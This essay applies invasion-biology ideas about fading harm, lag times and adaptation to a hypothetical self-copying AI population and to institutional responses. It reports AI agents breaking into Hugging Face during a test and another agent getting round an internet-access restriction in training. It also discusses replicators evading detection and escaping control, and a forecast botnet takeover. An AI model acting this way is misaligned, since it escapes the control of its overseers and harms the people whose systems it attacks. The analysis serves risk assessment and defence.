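Writers on AI risk have used ecological comparisons to argue that AI is dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) quotes Paul Christiano's comparison of machine-learning training with "natural ecosystems", in which patterns that expand their own influence can come to dominate. It also cites Dan Hendrycks, who argues that evolution tends to favour selfish species and that this probably applies to future AI systems.

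Someone could also use invasion biology to argue for optimism. The argument below is a reconstruction and does not follow any particular author. It has four premises:

1. Much of the harm comes from novelty, so preparation reduces it.
2. Institutions adjust faster than the population grows or improves.
3. The first harms leave institutions able to adjust.
4. What remains after adjustment is what people wanted to protect.

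Harm could persist in a different way if any one of these premises were false. If most of the harm does not come from novelty, experience will do little to reduce it. If institutions adjust too slowly, each system may become less harmful while total harm keeps growing. If the first harms badly damage the institutions, they may never adjust much. And if, in adjusting, people lose what they wanted to protect, the harm has only changed form.

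### Novelty and preparation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for preparation. It argues that controlling which AI systems companies develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It therefore urges societies to adapt as well, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. This resembles a fall in an invader's per-capita effect while its abundance stays the same.

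Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid harm, defend against it or remedy it afterwards, and apply this framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. Suppose self-copying AI systems were spreading through TV boxes and using them to attack hospitals. Even if the number of systems stayed the same, hospitals could reduce the damage by keeping vital equipment off the internet (avoidance), filtering traffic from the boxes (defence) and restoring records from backups (remedy).

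Unlike most native animals, institutions can prepare before a threat arrives. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it. In October 2026, for example, researchers' AI systems helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Banks, airlines and governments rushed to fix them, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, and the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to take vulnerable systems offline until they were fixed. Because researchers helped find the flaws, many organisations could act before attackers did.

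The main objection is that an AI population could keep producing new threats. A snake that has evolved to refuse toads can use the same defence next year. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation for a given capability, but an improving AI population would gain capabilities that institutions had not prepared for. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned that replicating models, unlike ordinary malware, could work out on their own how to attack unfamiliar devices.

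The delay before open-weight models match closed ones also seems to be getting shorter. AISI found that on cyber tasks, the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Once an open-weight model with a given capability is released, anyone can download it, and its developer can no longer withdraw it.

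Some harms do not depend on the invader being new. Zebra mussels remove plankton from a river no matter how long its fish have lived with them. An AI population running on hijacked computers would likewise use electricity and computing power even after everyone knew it was there. Preparation is therefore likely to reduce particular harms, such as attacks through a known flaw, more than it reduces the total harm from a population that keeps improving.

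### When growth outpaces adjustment

Suppose the number of AI systems doubles every D months, and adjustment halves the harm per system every L months. After t months, total harm is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D) × 2^(−t/L)

where H₀ is the total harm at the start. It falls only if L is shorter than D.

Suppose the number of systems doubles every 4 months (D = 4) and the harm from each one halves every 12 months (L = 12). After a year there are eight times as many systems, each doing half as much harm, so total harm is 8 × ½, or four times its starting level. If L is 3 instead, the harm per system halves four times in the year, and total harm falls to 8 × 1/16, or half its starting level.

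The condition is stricter if the systems also improve. Suppose that improvement alone would double the harm per system every C months. Total harm then falls only if

1/L > 1/D + 1/C

If D is 4 and C is 12, the right-hand side is 1/3, so total harm would fall only if adjustment halved the harm per system in less than three months.

Nobody can measure D for a lasting AI population because none exists. Palisade built a simulator that combines its measured success rates and copying times with an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that one model produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation, which means the population doubled about every 53 minutes if it started with a single copy. Palisade calls this an upper limit, and Anthropic expects real replicators to spread slowly.

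An AI population would eventually stop growing because it would run out of computers to take over. Suppose it levels off after the first year at eight times its original size, and the harm per system keeps halving every 12 months. Total harm would be four times its starting level after one year, twice after two, back to the starting level after three, and half after four. The harm would eventually fade, but it would stay above its starting level for the first three years.

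### Capability growth is a different quantity

Researchers have measured how fast AI capabilities are growing, which is different from how fast an AI population grows. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling at least every eight months. In May 2026, it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

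METR found a similar acceleration at Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a commentary by an OpenAI employee, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic had removed much of the supporting data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power had grown faster than its models' capabilities.

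None of these figures can replace D or C in the formulas. A model that can complete tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much harm, and it may never copy itself. But faster progress leaves institutions less time to prepare for each new capability.

### How quickly institutions have responded

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly people respond. During a test of hacking ability between 11 and 13 July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and acted to contain them.

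Changes beyond containment took longer. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and then paused further work with its most capable models. OpenAI acted faster this time, but its earlier changes had not prevented another failure.

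The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a lasting population. OpenAI was running them, so it could contain them once it knew what they were doing. As Anthropic pointed out, a self-copying population would have no central point to shut off. The response to a lasting population would therefore probably be slower than the July response.

A one-week delay matters more the faster the systems multiply. A population that doubled every four months would grow by about 4% in that week, while one that doubled every day would grow to 128 times its original size.

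In routine security work, software companies can fix flaws quickly, but installing the fixes takes longer. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 software flaws in November 2026, nearly twenty times as many as in November 2025, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026). But a fix protects only the computers whose owners install it, and IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #2* (2026) notes that AI has sped up attacks while patching remains slow. Google researchers had just reported an AI tool that turned published fixes into working attacks without human help. Each new fix can therefore increase the danger to anyone who delays installing it.

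Governments face a further delay because they often learn about new capabilities late. On 30 November, AISI's leaders published a letter warning the British prime minister that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them (summarised in Inc. Russia, 2026). AISI planned to present draft voluntary standards within weeks, three years after it began testing advanced models.

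AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, warned that faster AI progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. It added that progress could also slow, and the letter gives possible reasons, including shortages of computing power and training data. A slowdown would give institutions more time to adapt to existing capabilities, although an AI population could still grow even if its capabilities did not improve.

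The recent evidence therefore gives little reason to expect institutions to outpace an AI population that doubles within days. They might outpace one that takes years to double, especially if they can reach the devices it depends on. Cheap devices that nobody updates would probably be the hardest to protect.

### Surviving the first harms

Evolutionary rescue requires some animals to survive long enough to breed. Similarly, institutions need working communications, money and staff to adjust. They have some advantages over species, since a failed agency, unlike an extinct bird, can be replaced.

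Recent disruptions suggest institutions can recover from short shocks. In the first half of November 2026, Microsoft's business email failed for a day, a network fault stopped US flight departures for more than four hours, and Chase customers lost access to online banking. On 16 November, an attacker used a flaw in one website tool to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations. The researchers who discovered the attack published the details the same day. IPinfo observes that rival companies often help each other recover within hours.

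These events were a mild test, because the outages were probably unconnected and only the website attack was known to be deliberate (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). A persistent AI population could attack repeatedly and in many places at once. The website attack is also evidence of a weakness, because it reached so many organisations through one supplier.

Adjustment can itself do damage. Experts and US officials told CNA that hurried fixes were probably a major factor in the recent disruptions. Companies sometimes install emergency fixes within hours, without full testing, in software that other systems depend on. The Microsoft failure, for instance, began when a network change exposed a defect in a fix the company had been rolling out since the summer, according to IBTimes UK.

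Heavy early losses could also slow later adjustment. Suppose a country's security teams can handle 100 incidents a week. If 80 occur each week, the teams have time to improve their defences. If 150 occur, 500 unresolved incidents pile up in ten weeks, and nobody has time for improvements. The halving time L then lengthens as harm grows, so adjustment that was at first fast enough to reduce total harm could become too slow.

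Defenders could reduce this work if they could predict which software flaws attackers would use. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a cybersecurity firm, counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. But a population of AI systems could start exploiting flaws that human attackers had ignored because using them took too much work.

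RAND, a US research organisation, argues that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruption, matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily. In the worst cases it considers, resilience could determine whether organisations or even nations survive. Institutions have so far coped with failures lasting hours or days, which is weak evidence that they could keep adjusting under months of attacks.

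### What remains after adjustment

Many adjustments preserve what people value. A website still serves the same readers after a security fix, and a hospital that restores its records from a backup can treat the same patients. If most adjustments are like these, a lasting fall in harm would be a real recovery.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that the harms would fade. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could gradually lose influence as societies come to rely on AI. They say their concern matches a risk described by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which competitive pressure leads people to hand control to AI systems bit by bit. Institutions automate their internal work to move faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those also trade faster. In Critch and Russell's version, the automated industries together become able to sustain an economy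 without humans, and humanity dies out.

This argument mainly concerns AI systems that people choose to use, but it still applies here because institutions may need those systems to defend against escaped ones. Palisade expects AI agents eventually to dominate both attack and defense in cybersecurity. AISI's letter describes the same pressure inside AI companies. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, the companies will have to let other AI systems check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

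Suppose a bank loses money to 100 AI-driven frauds a month, then hands all payment decisions to its own AI system, and the number falls to 5. If the bank's staff can no longer understand the system's decisions or override them, they have lost control of the payments, and the 95% drop in fraud doesn't reflect that harm. The Texas ants present a similar problem, since the total number of species recovered while a native fire ant almost vanished.

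Fraud figures could also fall because the most vulnerable banks had closed. This would be an institutional version of the extinction filter. To distinguish it from adaptation, researchers would have to follow the same banks from before the first attacks and count those that failed.

Some evidence suggests that companies are already giving AI systems more control, for reasons other than defence. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let AI systems carry out actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI did not check how many people used the tools or whether the tools worked as claimed.

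It is uncertain how far such a handover would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption may be wrong, because if the loss of human control disrupted the economy, it could also cut off the money and chips that AI development needs, and the handover might stall. Human influence could still shrink considerably before that happened.

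Laws could also require people to keep the power to override automated defences. But if human approval slowed the response to an attack, there would be pressure to drop this requirement, and the pressure would be stronger the faster the attacking systems worked. Institutions could therefore outpace the AI population's growth by giving up some of the control they were trying to keep.

### Redesign, copying and planning

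An AI population could change much faster than a species. Wild parsnip took generations to regain its toxins, but a programmer, or a capable enough AI system, could redesign a self-copying program to restore a lost ability as soon as it became useful. There might then be no delay like the one that lets native species recover while an invader's defences are low.

Improvements could also spread differently in an AI population. A soapberry bug can pass a longer beak only to its offspring, but an AI system that developed a better way to avoid detection could send the method to every copy it could reach. The whole population might then improve at once, unless the copies had lost contact with each other.

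Defenders benefit from copying too. Engineers can distribute a fix for a software flaw to millions of computers, and the fix outlasts the engineers, whereas a lizard's learned fear of toads dies with the lizard. Copying speeds up both sides, so the outcome depends on who finds improvements first and how quickly each side installs them.

Selection could make the AI population seem less harmful without any redesign. A copy that slows its host computer or attacks a bank is likely to attract attention, so computer owners would tend to remove the most disruptive copies and miss the quiet ones. The quiet copies would become more common, as the milder strains of myxoma virus once did, but they might still be able to do serious damage.

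Unlike native species, defenders can also plan. They can study a population, choose a weakness that most of its copies share, and act in many countries at once, so they might eliminate the population instead of learning to live with it. AI can help them find that weakness. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told CNA that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. She said it allows companies to find ten times more flaws in their own systems. However, companies still have to fix those flaws without causing new failures, and Palisade's researchers regard the future balance between attack and defence as an open question.

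## Does expecting harms to fade lead to complacency?

Ecologists who have found that the harm from invasive species fades on its own reject the conclusion that acting early is less important. When harm shrinks with time, most of it falls in the early years, so a delay can allow nearly as much harm as it would if the harm were permanent. The same reasoning applies to a lasting population of AI systems, although recovery there would depend more on people choosing to pay for it. Nobody knows how often expecting harm to fade makes people complacent.

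### What ecologists advise

In *The negative ecological impacts of a globally introduced species decrease with time*, Závorka and colleagues argue that the fading harm from brown trout does not justify neglecting invasions. Local extinctions and changes in native species' traits matter for conservation, even if they lower the harm that researchers measure later. Where vulnerable fish have disappeared from a stream, protecting it earlier would still have been worthwhile.

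Thakur and colleagues found that losses of plant diversity deepen over time while changes to soil fade. According to the University of Bern, this contrast helps managers see when to act fast and when patient monitoring is wiser. This suggests protecting native plants soon after an invader arrives, and continuing to measure the soil before paying to restore it. But these findings are averages over many invasions. Where melaleuca litter is slowly turning a Florida wetland into dry ground, waiting for the soil to recover would be a mistake.

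### Fading harm still adds up

Suppose an invader does harm at a rate of H₀ a year when it arrives, and the rate halves every T years. Adding up the harm over all future years gives

total harm = H₀ × T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × H₀ × T

If the rate of harm halves every 30 years, the total harm equals about 43 years of harm at the starting rate, compared with about 4.3 years if it halves every 3 years. A halving time of 30 years would be fast for some invaders. If the fitted line for invasive grasses in the pot experiments of Iacarella and colleagues continued at the same slope, the loss to a neighbouring plant would take about 158 years to halve.

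The total damage also depends on how severe the harm is at first. An invader that initially does ten times as much harm per year, but whose harm halves every 3 years instead of every 30, does the same total damage.

Suppose managers could end the harm completely but waited ten years to do so. If the harm were constant, the delay would allow ten years of harm at the starting rate. If the harm halved every 30 years, the delay would allow 8.9 years' worth, only about a tenth less. If it halved every 3 years, the delay would allow 3.9 years' worth out of a total of 4.3, leaving managers almost nothing to prevent. Rapid fading therefore weakens the case for acting late much more than the case for acting early.

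The expectation that harm will fade can still be a reason not to act at all, depending on how fast it fades. If eradication costs as much as ten years of harm at the starting rate, eradication is worthwhile when the harm halves every 30 years but a waste of money when the harm halves every 3. Someone who expects harm to fade therefore has to estimate the rate.

### Losses that cannot be undone

The formula assumes that each year's harm ends with the year, which is wrong for extinctions because they are permanent. Suppose an invader eliminates 0.1 native species a year at first, and this rate halves every 30 years. After a century the rate has fallen by 90%, but the invader has eliminated about 3.9 species.

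An AI population could also do damage that no later adjustment would repair. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a single AI-aided attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. Hospitals and power companies might defend themselves much better afterward, and the yearly harm might fall steeply, but the first attack would already have done most of the damage.

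### Harm that appears late

Low harm twenty years after an invasion can mean that the harm has faded or that it has hardly begun. *Lag times and exotic species* (Crooks, 2005) describes introduced species that stay scarce for decades before their numbers explode, and others that become more aggressive with time. Steady growth can explain some of this delay. A population of 10 animals that doubles every two years reaches only 320 after 10 years but 10,240 after 20, with no change in the species or its surroundings. Other lags last much longer than steady growth would explain, and may end when the invader or its environment changes.

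Such lags seem to be common in at least one well-studied group. Aagaard and Lockwood (2013) found them in 15 of 17 introduced bird species in Hawaii, lasting from 8 to 39 years with an average of 17. The study measured population growth rather than harm, but a manager who judged these birds after ten years would often have done so before the lag ended.

Crooks concludes that managers should assume any invader could do harm, because a long period with little impact is a poor predictor of its later effects. He also warns that managers who mistake a lag for harmlessness may miss the time when action would have worked. His rule is hard to apply as it stands, because the impacts of most non-native species are unknown and treating them all as potentially harmful gives managers no way to decide where to start.

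Economists have looked for traits that could help with that choice. Resources for the Future's *Examining the Benefits of Invasive Species Prevention* reports a theoretical analysis in which, other things being equal, species with short lags did the most severe damage. This is consistent with Crooks, because a long lag postpones damage, which reduces the total over any fixed period but also makes the species easier to underestimate.

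Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argues that people could easily dismiss the attack on Hugging Face in July because it injured nobody and cost little, but that a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, but it shows a way for a lag to end that has no close parallel in the Hawaiian birds, because developers can release a more capable model at any time.

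### Adjustment that people pay for

Some native species recover only because people were alarmed enough to pay for control of the invader. Guam's starlings, for example, have increased partly because of snake trapping. If managers took the increase as proof that snakes were becoming harmless and stopped trapping, the birds would probably decline again.

For AI, the same mistake could make total harm rise instead of fall. Total harm falls only while defenders halve the harm per system faster than the number of systems doubles. If defenders cut their budgets because they hear that harm always fades, they may fall behind, and relying on the forecast will have made it false.

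Success can also lead to complacency, because when spending keeps harm low, the spending can look unnecessary. To test whether it reduced harm, researchers would have to compare organisations that prepared with similar ones that did not.

### The case for expecting adjustment

Expecting institutions to adjust can also be a reason to spend more. If hospitals could never learn to withstand AI-driven attacks, money for backups and staff training would be wasted, and the only option would be to prevent the attacks. Expecting adjustment can also keep people from expensive overreactions, like the long campaign against devil's claw in Australia.

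The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument of this kind about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic new policies, and that its largest effects will take decades. A normal technology can still be a major one, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

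Their main reason is that a technology affects society only when people use it, and organisations change slowly. Electric generators were widespread for nearly 40 years before they clearly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. On this view, institutions are slow to adjust to AI, but AI is also slow to disrupt them, so a hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system has that time to discover its faults.

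That protection is much weaker against AI systems that copy themselves, because they can spread without anyone deciding to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor list an AI agent that escapes and copies itself among the ways their optimism could prove wrong. They discuss it as a form of misalignment, in which AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue partly that organisations would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, but this would not stop a system that had escaped. Their other defence, better cybersecurity and tougher infrastructure, would still help.

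They want governments to build resilience before harm occurs, so that any harm is smaller. Examples include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government, all of which they expect to be useful whatever AI turns out to be like.

They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies. If many services relied on one model, a single flaw could expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) adds that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though inspectors could track a physical material, enriched uranium.

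But some of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be dangerous if they were wrong. They favour releasing models openly, for competition and defence, but acknowledge that this could make a far more capable AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. With a self-copying population, that change might come too late, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

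*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It does not reject all their policies, and argues that defensive abilities matter even more if AI is abnormal. Narayanan later said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Two months after the talk, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. The two statements are compatible because a process can start gradually, and Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that faster research would not remove the delays in putting AI to use.

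### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner expects less time than Narayanan and Kapoor do. She reasons that training the best model costs more each year, but matching what an older model could do costs less. A capability that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters today may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. Governments could limit access to it for a while, but they would need ever more intrusive surveillance to do so permanently.

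She therefore proposes preparing during that interval, which she and AISI call an adaptation buffer. For example, once the best models can help a novice attack a power grid, governments could use the time before that ability becomes widely available to train grid operators, support new defensive software, and plan how to restore power. Better forecasts would let governments start preparing earlier, and short delays in releasing models would give those preparations more time to work.

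Toner thinks the length of this buffer and the difficulty of the work limit adjustment. She would not be confident of avoiding catastrophe if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all. AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, which suggests that some buffers are already short. This finding does not directly test her figure of a couple of years, because many open-weight models are too large to run on a laptop.

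Toner explicitly limits her argument to people misusing AI. She points out that societies have long experience of new tools reaching criminals but no experience of machines more capable than people, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work if AI systems escaped human control. Her proposal is therefore weakest for escaped AI systems, the population that most resembles an invasive species. She adds that anyone who finishes her essay thinking "we can all relax" has misunderstood it.

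### Slowing development to gain time

Amodei thinks that preparation cannot keep up unless AI companies slow down. In his September essay, he says adjustment is limited by how fast safety research moves compared with how fast models improve. He proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreed limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the independent evaluators.

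Amodei argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026) lists four uses he has in mind: tighter day-to-day operations, training models to behave as intended, finding out what happens inside them, and testing them more thoroughly. These would mainly make new models safer, and would do less to help a hospital defend itself against copies that had already escaped.

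The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, 2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei again rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He suggested a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

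Several critics replied within two days that this would gain too little time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of each measure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay to fully automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months |
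| Wait of 14 days, if Anthropic kept to it throughout | About 2 weeks |

He estimated that the six-week training delay would add only 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, because Anthropic's other research would continue meanwhile. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

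The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

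How much a delay helps depends on how quickly institutions use it. If they need 12 months to halve the harm from a given capability, Lifland's two months would reduce it by about 11%, while the year or two that Amodei hoped for would reduce it by 50% to 75%. If they do nothing with the time, the delay only postpones the harm.
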